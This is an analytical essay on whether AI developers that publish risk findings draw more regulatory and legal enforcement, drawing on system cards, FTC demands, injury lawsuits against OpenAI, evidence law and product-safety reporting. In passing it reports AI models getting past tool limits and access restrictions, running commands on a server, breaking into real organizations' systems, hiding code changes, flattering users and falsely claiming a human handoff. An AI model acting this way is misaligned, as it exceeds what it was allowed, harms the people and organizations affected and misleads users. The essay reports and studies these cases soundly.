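# Do AI Developers That Disclose More About Model Risks Draw More Enforcement?

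## What AI developers publish about risk and who can act on it

Large AI developers publish documents about the risks of their models, including safety test results, descriptions of safeguards, and accounts of harmful things a model has done. Customers and researchers use these documents to judge how far to trust a model, but regulators, state attorneys general and lawyers for injured people can read them too. A company's own description of a danger is very good evidence for a lawyer who has to show that the company knew about it.

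If publishing a danger makes an investigation or a lawsuit more likely, the developer that publishes most may be the easiest to pursue, and a rival that tests little and publishes less may gain an advantage. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) listed legal liability among the obstacles to sharing safety information. They also saw a risk that a legal duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously. That would be worse than secrecy, because flaws can't be fixed if nobody looks for them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pressure on companies that use their own models in-house. A company that admits its models run with little human oversight "could attract public or regulatory scrutiny", and pressure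 to publish could discourage it from examining its own practices closely.

Both papers reason from incentives, and neither measures how often developers hold back information. There is also a reasonable case for the opposite effect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, argues that disclosure combined with outside verification could reduce a company's exposure to liability, because the company could show that it followed best practice. On this account, companies that depart from good practice draw the extra scrutiny.

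### What developers publish

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the extra safeguards that stop Fable from performing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. It also raises the company's estimate of alignment risk, the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that version's card, whose subjects include biological threats, cyber capabilities, influence campaigns and prompt injection (planted text that hijacks a model). No federal law requires a system card, but California now requires large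 developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, and a system card is a natural place to do so.

Red-team reports describe deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully and what those attempts found. In 2026, Anthropic published case studies of AI agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript or coached a human proxy. The researchers wanted concrete failures that other developers could measure and guard against. Publishing these reports is largely voluntary. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a US company that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to publish it unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a sector-specific rule. Developers could often withhold their worst test results without breaking any law, so red-team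 reports are the documents they would be most likely to stop publishing if doing so exposed them to enforcement.

A safety framework sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the September system card applies two of the policy's thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, which concern chemical and biological weapons. Under the same policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, as Charnock and colleagues note. A framework contains commitments as well as findings, so a developer can get into trouble for not doing what it promised.

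An incident report describes something harmful or unauthorized that a model did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, groups such actions into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past the limits of its web tool. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organizations, partly at their request, but it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Companies can usually choose whether to publish an incident, but some private reporting is now compulsory. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the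 European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days.

A developer's legal risk from a disclosure depends as much on who receives it as on what it says. An injured user's lawyer can't quote a confidential report to a regulator when filing suit. Confidentiality protects the developer much less against the regulator itself. Charnock and colleagues, who favor sharing sensitive details through private channels, concede that doing so limits reputational damage but can't stop officials from finding a company's practices inadequate.

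### What officials can do with it

Enforcement covers any official step against a firm, and the steps differ enormously in what they establish.

| Step | Who takes it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | A regulator, an attorney general or a legislative committee | Nothing about fault; the firm can often decline to answer |
| Compulsory demand | An agency or attorney general with investigative powers; in the US often a civil investigative demand for documents or testimony | Nothing about fault; a court can order the firm to comply |
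| Complaint | An agency or attorney general, in court or before an administrative judge | An allegation that the firm has to answer |
| Settlement | The firm and the authority, sometimes with a court's approval | Terms that bind the firm, frequently without any admission |
| Judgment or fine | A court, or a regulator that has the power to fine | A finding that the firm broke the law, usually open to appeal |

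In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. The Securities and Exchange Commission polices what public companies tell investors. Merken and Scarcella write that the Justice Department could also use existing fraud, securities and computer-crime statutes against a developer that knowingly or recklessly let its system commit a crime. State attorneys general can enforce state consumer protection laws, and California's new AI law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

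Injured users can also sue, and they depend on published documents more than an agency does. An agency can compel a company to hand over internal files before accusing anyone of anything. A private plaintiff normally gets those files only after filing a complaint, and often only after a judge has refused to dismiss it. A system card therefore mostly affects whether an agency decides to investigate, but it can determine whether a plaintiff has enough information to file a complaint that survives dismissal.

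Requests and fines should not go into the same tally, as the events of October 14, 2026 illustrate. That day the FTC sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Such demands gather evidence ahead of possible litigation. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Counting each step as one point would give the demand to Anthropic the same weight as the lawsuit against OpenAI, although only the lawsuit involves an accusation of lawbreaking.

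Raw counts are also flawed because one investigation can generate many steps. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The demand made the inquiry more burdensome for Anthropic but brought it no closer to a finding of fault. Requests and demands are a decent measure of which companies have attracted official attention but a poor measure of which ones end up penalized, and disclosure could easily affect the two differently.

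### Three claims that sound like one

People who say that regulators punish openness may have quite different things in mind.

The most modest version of the claim is that disclosure supplies evidence in a case that would have been brought anyway. Suppose a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, the person is badly hurt, and the family sues. Their lawyer finds a system card in which the developer described this failure. Without the card, the family would still sue, but with a weaker case. Researchers can check this kind of claim by looking at what complaints quote. Disclosure can also help the developer, which can use the same card to show that it tested for the problem and warned people about it.

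A stronger version of the claim is that disclosure causes the case, and that no official would have acted without the document. The best recent example is from the days around Anthropic's October incident report. On October 8 the company told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. On October 9 it briefed the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. The task force announced the same day that AI companies must report and remedy such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, likewise traced the task force's first "action" to the Anthropic incident.

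That sequence strongly suggests that the disclosure prompted the announcement. But the announcement applied to every AI company, specified no penalties, and threatened firms over "delayed notification" and inadequate repairs. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force was still telling developers to report incidents when it began its formal work a week later. If officials ever back the threat with penalties, Anthropic's disclosure will have made it riskier for any AI company to stay silent.

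The FTC subpoenas fit less well with the idea that disclosure draws enforcement. They came five days after the October report, but the inquiry was older. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the agency had launched its probe in the summer and had said publicly that it was investigating the two companies about two weeks before the subpoenas. The October report therefore cannot have started the inquiry, though earlier disclosures might have. The influence can also run the other way, with companies publishing more because they know officials are watching.

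The broadest version of the claim is that firms that disclose fare worse overall than firms that stay silent. Testing it requires a comparison across companies that includes what happens to silent firms when the information they withheld comes out. Disclosure could bring a developer an extra investigation and still leave it better off than a competitor that hid a similar incident and paid a larger penalty for hiding it. Developers care about this comparison because they compete with one another. Kolt and colleagues observed that a company may hesitate to report if it has no assurance that its competitors will expose themselves to similar business risks.

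### What can distort the comparison

The number of users is the most obvious confounder. ChatGPT has a far larger consumer audience than Claude, so more people can be harmed while using it and more can sue. Anyone who compares lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic without accounting for this may mistake an effect of audience size for an effect of what the companies publish.

Severity of harm is harder to account for. A child's injury calls for a different response than a mistaken visa application, whatever the developer has published about either. Developers that disclose more also tend to report minor incidents. Anthropic considered the actions in its October report significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had described in July and September. If a company's list includes the misuse of URL shorteners, officials will ignore much of the list, and the company will appear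 to face little enforcement per incident even if officials respond harshly to its serious incidents.

Political conflict may also lead to enforcement that looks, from outside, just like a response to disclosure. An administration quarreling with a developer over something else may seize on a document it would have overlooked from a friendlier company. Curi placed the FTC's demands among several steps the Trump administration was taking to be firm with AI companies, and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the task force that Anthropic briefed.

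Nobody can count hidden incidents, and no amount of careful matching removes this confounder. Even a developer that searches its own records can miss them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company began its review only after OpenAI disclosed an incident in July 2026. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer that never ran such a search would have had no incidents to report. Legal duties to report do not fully solve this problem. Bommasani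 and colleagues point to evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

Comparing investigations per reported incident can be badly misleading. In a hypothetical year, two developers each have ten incidents. One reports all ten and the other reports two. If officials investigate half of the reported incidents, the open developer faces five investigations and the quiet one faces one. The rate per reported incident is the same for both, but the rate per actual incident is five times higher for the open developer. An outsider cannot calculate this difference because only twelve of the twenty incidents were reported.

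## Injury lawsuits: published findings as proof of what a developer knew

Injured users and bereaved families have been suing OpenAI since August 2025, and their complaints show how lawyers use a developer's own publications. In the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued after he died by suicide in April 2025. He had been talking with ChatGPT for months. His parents blame the human-like manner of GPT-4o, the model he used, and its sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear (Fortune, 2025). Tech Justice Law, a legal organization that represents many of the plaintiffs, lists seven related suits that drew press coverage in November 2025. It announced three more in a press release on October 16, 2026.

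These plaintiffs build their cases on chat logs, which they already had, so very likely all of them would have sued even without a published system card. The publications instead affect the strength of the case, by different amounts at different steps of the claim.

### From defect to punitive damages

Product liability law applies only to products, and until recently it was unclear whether a chatbot counted as one. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional personas. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January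 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree.

The plaintiff then has to show a defect. Under California law, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. A published failure rate is useful evidence of the dangers, but it doesn't prove a defect by itself, because every chatbot fails some of its tests. The developer can also cite the same results to argue that its model improved on the previous one. Often the plaintiff doesn't need published results. In one of the other suits, as summarized by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT told their son it was handing him over to a human when it wasn't, which they can allege from the transcript alone.

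A maker also has a duty to warn, which in California covers dangers it knew about and dangers the science of the day would have revealed. A system card that describes a danger largely settles whether the developer knew about it. If a developer published nothing, other people's research may still show what it could have known. Madison Askins, who was wounded in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman prepare. *Madison Askins v. OpenAI Foundation Complaint* (2026) quotes Anthropic's published work on "persona vectors", patterns inside a model that researchers can adjust to make it more or less sycophantic, to argue that chatbot personality is a design choice that OpenAI controls.

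A developer can defend itself by pointing to a warning it gave, but a system card is a poor warning because researchers and corporate customers read it, not teenagers doing homework. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and told users not to treat ChatGPT as their only source of truth.

Negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done with the knowledge it had at the time, so the date of a disclosure matters. A company that described a danger in March can't deny knowing about it in April. If it first described the danger in August, it may have learned of it only in July, and a plaintiff who was hurt in April needs other evidence. Disclosure can also help the developer, because a model card recording that it tested for a problem, found it and reduced it before release is decent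 evidence of reasonable care.

Disclosure matters least for causation. The plaintiff has to show that the defect or the missing warning was a substantial factor in this injury. Chat logs can establish that, but a failure rate measured across thousands of test prompts can't. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also quotes a California statute that bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

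A published finding can hurt a developer most when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes conscious disregard for other people's safety, which requires that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge is otherwise difficult to prove, but a document in which the company measured the danger before launch provides the evidence. However, a company that publicly disclosed a risk and described its safeguards looks less indifferent to it. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, recognized both effects, noting that information about AI systems can make cases easier to bring and that defendants can benefit from evidence of defensible processes.

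### What the complaints quote

Five complaints, including Askins, give a fair picture of how this works. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott et al., 2025) is the most detailed. Alice Carrier's mother sued over her daughter's suicide in July 2025. In the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law, 2026), a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ before he tried to kill himself. Allan Brooks alleges in his amended complaint (Tech Justice Law, 2025) that ChatGPT fed his delusions.

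| What OpenAI published | Who quotes it | What they use it to argue |
|---|---|---|
| Model Spec, its rules for how models should behave (May 2024 and February 2025 versions) | Raine, Askins | Defective design; in Raine also knowledge and negligence |
| Post on a sycophantic update (April 29, 2025) | Raine, Carrier, Lines, Askins | A design that sought engagement; in Askins, that OpenAI controls how sycophantic its models are |
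| Follow-up post on the same update (May 2, 2025) | Askins | Disregard of risk: user approval outweighed testers' concerns |
| GPT-5 system card (August 7, 2025) | Raine, Brooks | Inadequate testing of GPT-4o, and concealment |
| Post on safeguards in long conversations (August 26, 2025) | Raine, Brooks, Carrier, Askins | In Raine: defect, negligence, failure to warn; elsewhere, known weaknesses or an ability to step in |
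| Figures on users in distress (October 27, 2025) | Brooks | Foreseeable harm and missing safeguards |

The Model Spec, which OpenAI publishes to show how it wants its models to behave rather than to disclose risks, probably helps the Raines most. Their lawyers compared versions of OpenAI's guidelines. Under the 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for content that promoted self-harm. Under the May 2024 version, it was supposed to give distressed users room to talk, point them to help, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and asked for extra care instead. Both changes came before Adam's death. Because OpenAI published its instructions, the plaintiffs could identify dated design decisions to attack before seeing any internal files.

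OpenAI's GPT-5 system card also reports scores for the older GPT-4o, and Edelson and colleagues infer that the company had originally tested that model with one prompt at a time. On that kind of test, GPT-4o scored 100 percent in the self-harm instructions category. In conversations of several turns, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, it scored 73.5 percent. The lawyers argue that the earlier perfect score gave an illusion of safety. Tech Justice Law makes the same argument for Brooks, but without citing the 73.5 percent figure.

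This is an example of the incentive problem. The damaging number exists because OpenAI built a harder test, ran its old model through it and published the result. But the card appeared almost four months after Adam died. It is good evidence that GPT-4o was unreliable in long conversations, and fairly good evidence that the earlier testing was weak. It doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI had seen a score like 73.5 percent while he was alive.

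The post about long conversations has the same weakness. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025) reported that OpenAI published it on the day the Raines sued, so it can't have prompted the suit. OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows longer. In the amended complaint, the lawyers use this statement to support three claims. They argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect safety features to degrade in normal use (defect), that OpenAI knew they did and kept promoting the product (negligence), and that a reasonable company would have told families (failure to warn). The last two, both negligence claims, also include the allegation of malice.

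OpenAI wrote only that it had "learned over time" about the problem. The lawyers don't say whether the company found out during testing or in the months after release, and that difference could decide the case on knowledge and malice. They also weaken their argument a little elsewhere in the complaint, where they call the degradation story a distraction from what they say was the real fault, dropping the old refusal rule.

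Four of the five complaints quote the sycophancy post, although its timing fits the cases worst. OpenAI wrote on April 29, 2025 that "last week's" update to GPT-4o had relied too much on short-term feedback, and that the model had "skewed towards responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". That update came after Lines tried to kill himself (March 28), Adam Raine died (April 11) and the Florida shooting took place (April 17). Carrier died in July, more than two months after OpenAI withdrew the update. The complaints in Raine and Lines quote the admission without saying which update it concerned.

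Plaintiffs can fairly reply that the April update exaggerated a trait GPT-4o already had, and internal tests might support them. The Askins lawyers also draw a more modest inference from the post, that if OpenAI could turn sycophancy up and then back down within days, it controlled how sycophantic the model was. The problem of dates doesn't affect that inference. Their argument from the follow-up post, in which OpenAI admitted launching despite testers' unease, is weaker because that post concerned the same late-April update.

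Brooks's lawyers rely on the October statistics. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed signs of a mental health emergency such as psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The plaintiffs cite the figures to show that harm was foreseeable, and the figures support that claim, because a company can't call vulnerable users unforeseeable after estimating that it has more than a million of them. The figures are much weaker evidence of causation, because any service with 800 million users will have many who are in crisis, regardless of how its product affects them.

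### Which of this a jury gets to see

Lawyers can quote nearly anything in a complaint, but evidence must meet stricter rules before jurors see it. Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when the other side offers them, including statements by employees about their work. California has similar exemptions for a party's own and authorized statements. A plaintiff can therefore use a system card against the developer that wrote it.

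The developer can't use the same exemption to offer its own card in its favor. It needs an engineer to testify about the tests, or another route such as the exception for routine business records. It can also offer the card simply to prove that it gave a warning. Rule 106 gives the developer some protection if the plaintiff reads out a damaging paragraph, because the developer can insist that jurors also hear whatever fairness requires them to consider with it. A card that puts each finding next to its safeguard is therefore safer to publish than one that separates them.

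Rule 407 is the main protection for companies that fix safety problems. A plaintiff in federal court can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff can still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was.

The protection has gaps that matter for AI developers. Many federal courts protect only the repair, not the investigation that led to it, so a company's published postmortem may be admitted even though the fix is excluded. California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version does not apply to strict liability claims, which are the first two claims in both Raine and Lines. The parental controls that OpenAI announced after the Raines sued could therefore be admitted on those claims but excluded on negligence. Askins sued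 in federal court, where Rule 407 covers both strict liability and negligence claims. The protection also covers only measures taken after the injury, so OpenAI can't invoke it in Carrier's case for its April 2025 rollback.

Companies have long argued that they need a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would let them study their own failures without having to give the results to opponents in lawsuits. A few courts have accepted the idea, but most have rejected it or kept it very narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a cruise line's routine safety reviews. The judges thought companies had plenty of other reasons to conduct such reviews, chiefly to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow. Their reasoning addresses the worry that companies will stop studying their failures if the results can be used against them, but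 it rests on the judges' view of incentives rather than on any measurement. California courts cannot create the privilege themselves, because only a statute can create a privilege there.

Legal privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice and, with exceptions, material that a company prepares because it expects litigation. If outside counsel hires a red team after a death to help defend a claim, the results will often stay confidential. Ordinary testing before a release is harder to shield, because the company would have done it anyway. On similar reasoning, a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on its data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had commissioned it. The privilege also covers communications, not the underlying facts, and publishing a document gives up its confidentiality, so a developer can't keep a bad test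 result privileged while citing it as proof of its diligence.

A company that uses lawyers to suppress research can lose attorney-client privilege over their advice. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC ruled that Meta couldn't withhold certain communications in which its lawyers had advised researchers to block or alter findings about harm to teenagers. The judge applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and said it had destroyed no findings.

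### What silence protects

Plaintiffs can get documents that a developer never published, which limits how much keeping quiet protects it. Once a suit survives a motion to dismiss, discovery gives plaintiffs access, within reason, to any relevant document that isn't privileged. They may get some material earlier, through leaks and other people's lawsuits.

The complaints against OpenAI draw heavily on press reports and other lawsuits. In the Carrier case, Tech Justice Law argues that the company's leaders knowingly cut corners, citing testimony by former executives and directors in *Musk v. Altman* and testers who told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety testing into about a week. The Askins lawyers quote an email in which OpenAI's head of alignment warned its board that safety was coming third, which they found in the Florida Attorney General's suit against the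 company. They took another internal message from *The New Yorker*. Edelson and colleagues cite a hearing in a copyright case to describe how OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests. These sources give more support than any system card to the allegations that matter most for punitive damages.

Meta is a harder test because it tried to keep its research on teenagers private. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents, including a slide about Instagram on which researchers had written, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta objected that the figure covered only girls who already reported such issues. Discovery later turned up Project Mercury, a 2020 study described in court filings unsealed in November 2025. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety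 and loneliness. Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs said the company had buried evidence of harm, and Meta said the study's method was flawed.

Internal documents then featured heavily in two trials in early 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman alleged that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Jurors heard about Project Myst, an unpublished Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents, which found that parental supervision had little to do with how well teenagers controlled their use. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta responsible for 70 percent. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties in a case the state brought under its consumer protection law.

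Jurors in both trials saw much other evidence, so nobody can say how much the research contributed. But the research reached court even though it was unpublished, and keeping it secret gave the plaintiffs a second accusation. OpenAI faces a milder version of that accusation from critics who say it disclosed too late. If it had described the weakness that appears in long conversations a year earlier, the Raines could easily have proved that it knew, but their case for concealment would have been much weaker.

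A developer does gain something by keeping its findings private. Discovery only reaches a company that somebody has sued, so a developer with few consumers and loyal staff may keep a bad result private forever. A published document is available on the first day to every lawyer in the country, including those with weak cases, and it makes early settlements more expensive. For a company as large and closely watched as OpenAI or Meta, I expect the advantage of not publishing to be small, since the documents tend to come out anyway.

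### Jurors and companies that studied the risk

Plaintiffs were using companies' internal documents against them long before AI. In a 1973 memo, an engineer at General Motors estimated what deaths in fuel-fed fires cost the company. The engineer assumed 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each and divided the $100 million total by 41 million vehicles, which gave about $2.40 per vehicle. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had seen the memo awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The trial judge later cut that to about $1.1 billion.

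Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether jurors punish a company for weighing the costs and benefits of a safety improvement. Nearly 500 jury-eligible adults read written accounts of a carmaker that had decided against such an improvement. In some versions the company had done no formal analysis, and in others it had compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save, using either roughly what courts awarded for a death or the higher figure that federal regulators used. The mock jurors were harsher on companies that had done an analysis. They also awarded more when the company had used the higher value of life, even though a company that values lives more highly is taking more care. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, meaning that jurors used the larger figure as a starting point for their award.

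The experiment supports the fear that a careful company can look worse than a careless one, but its conditions differ from those of a lawsuit over a system card. Participants read short summaries and decided alone, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. They seem to have been offended that a company put a price on human life, and a table of refusal rates contains no such price. Every company in the experiment had also left the danger in place, whereas a developer often publishes a finding together with the fix. Viscusi did not vary whether the company had told the public, so the results can't separate the effect of disclosing a risk from the effect of having studied it. Since 2003 the US Supreme Court has also limited what an angry jury can award, holding that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages.

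### Europe's rule on withheld evidence

Secrecy will soon be less useful to developers in the European Union. The new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed from December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not fault. Damage includes medically recognized harm to psychological health, which would cover many of the injuries alleged against OpenAI.

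European claimants have traditionally lacked anything like American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. It presumes the same if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

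If a developer has bad test results in its files, refusing to produce them could hurt its case as much as the results would. Published findings still help claimants, because they can make a claim plausible enough for a court to order the developer to disclose other evidence. But what the developer knew matters far less under the directive than in California. The developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, though member states may restrict that defense and a competitor's published paper could defeat it. The directive also doesn't provide for punitive damages, so claimants have little opportunity to use disclosures to seek them, which is the use American developers have most reason to fear.

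A court can order a company to produce only evidence that it has, so a developer that never ran a test has no results to withhold. National courts will also have to decide how little evidence makes a claim plausible, and they have no cases to guide them yet. Products marketed before the deadline stay under the 1985 rules.

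## Product safety regulators: reported defects and concealed ones

A company that learns of a product hazard must report it to US product safety regulators, who can fine it for failing to do so. In an injury lawsuit, by contrast, a company's written record of a danger gives its opponent evidence.

### The duty to report

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer goods to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that isn't sure can investigate first, normally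 for no more than ten working days, but CPSC staff advise companies to report "when in doubt."

Filing a report does not count as admitting a defect, and the company can deny in the report itself that the product is defective. The agency must keep the report confidential unless an exception applies, such as when the company consents or has agreed to a recall. But an injured customer who sues can still seek the company's copy in discovery, and the denial doesn't prevent a jury from hearing about the complaints and test results behind the report.

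Under its regulations, the CPSC treats a company as knowing what a reasonable company in its position would have known if it had taken due care. A company therefore can't postpone its duty to report by ignoring a large number of warranty claims.

To use the Fast Track recall program, a company has to stop selling the product and be ready to start a recall within 20 working days. According to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*, it also needs an approved remedy (a refund, or a tested repair or replacement), a joint news release with the agency and a notice on its homepage. In return, CPSC staff make no preliminary determination that the product contains a defect creating a substantial hazard. The law firm Mintz (2015) noted that some companies want to avoid that determination because of product liability. A plaintiff would want to show jurors a government finding of a defect. The benefit is smaller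 than under environmental law, where self-reporting can erase much of a penalty, and Fast Track gives no immunity to a company that reported late.

### What late reporting costs

*The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (Henry, O'Donnell and Gopal, 2026) describes how Shimano, a maker of bicycle parts, received thousands of warranty claims between 2013 and 2022 about cranksets that came apart, along with dozens of complaints from people who were seriously hurt. Shimano changed the design or manufacturing nine times in those years and recalled some of the cranksets in September 2023. In March 2026 it still agreed to a civil penalty of $11.5 million for the delay. The nine changes probably weakened Shimano's position by making it hard to argue that it had seen no problem.

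Two more settlements followed that year. In June, Daikin, which makes heating and cooling equipment, agreed to pay $8.5 million and accept a compliance monitor over a fire hazard, according to the *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on Daikin’s $8.5 Million Civil Penalty* (Feldman, 2026). In August, the treadmill maker Johnson Health Tech agreed to pay $16.875 million, close to the maximum for a related series of violations, which a law firm article on Mondaq puts at $17.15 million. The company had already paid two penalties for similar failures, according to the *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (Feldman, 2026).

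These penalties are large but rare. Arnold & Porter's *Shimano, Inc. and Shimano North America Holding, Inc. Agree to Settle CPSC* (2026) counted only two penalty settlements in fiscal 2025, while the agency announces hundreds of recalls in a typical year. Most companies that recall a product never pay a penalty for reporting late. The penalties also come only from cases the agency discovered, so they can't show how often concealment works.

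Concealment worked for a long time for Royal Sovereign, an importer of portable air conditioners. Prosecutors alleged that the company knew of about 16 fires in July 2010 and told the CPSC about two that November, according to Mondaq. At least 12 more fires followed, but the company gave the agency nothing further until June 2021. It was defunct by the time it pleaded guilty in 2025, and a penalty that comes 15 years late for a defunct company does little to deter anyone. Arnold & Porter (2025) reported a civil penalty of $16.025 million, the maximum available, with all but $100,000 suspended. The law firm Buchalter (2026) listed an $8 million criminal fine against an unnamed company, which is very likely Royal Sovereign because it owed the same restitution, $395,786.

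### Crash reports from automated vehicles

Automated vehicles are the closest AI example, because their makers have to report crashes whether or not they think the software was at fault. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) imposed this requirement in June 2021 through its Standing General Order, which applies only to the companies it names, currently 106. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in the conditions they are built for, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

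NHTSA has amended the order three times, in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. Until the latest amendment, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report on the tenth day. They now have five days if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an air bag deploys, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed, and many lesser crashes go into a monthly report. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage are exempt. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on this paperwork, down from 31,319. NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

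Companies must report even unverified allegations, including ones they learn of from a lawsuit or the news. NHTSA publishes the reports every month. A company can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla withheld those accounts for years, while Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, left its own public. Even when reporting is mandatory, some companies let the public see much more than others.

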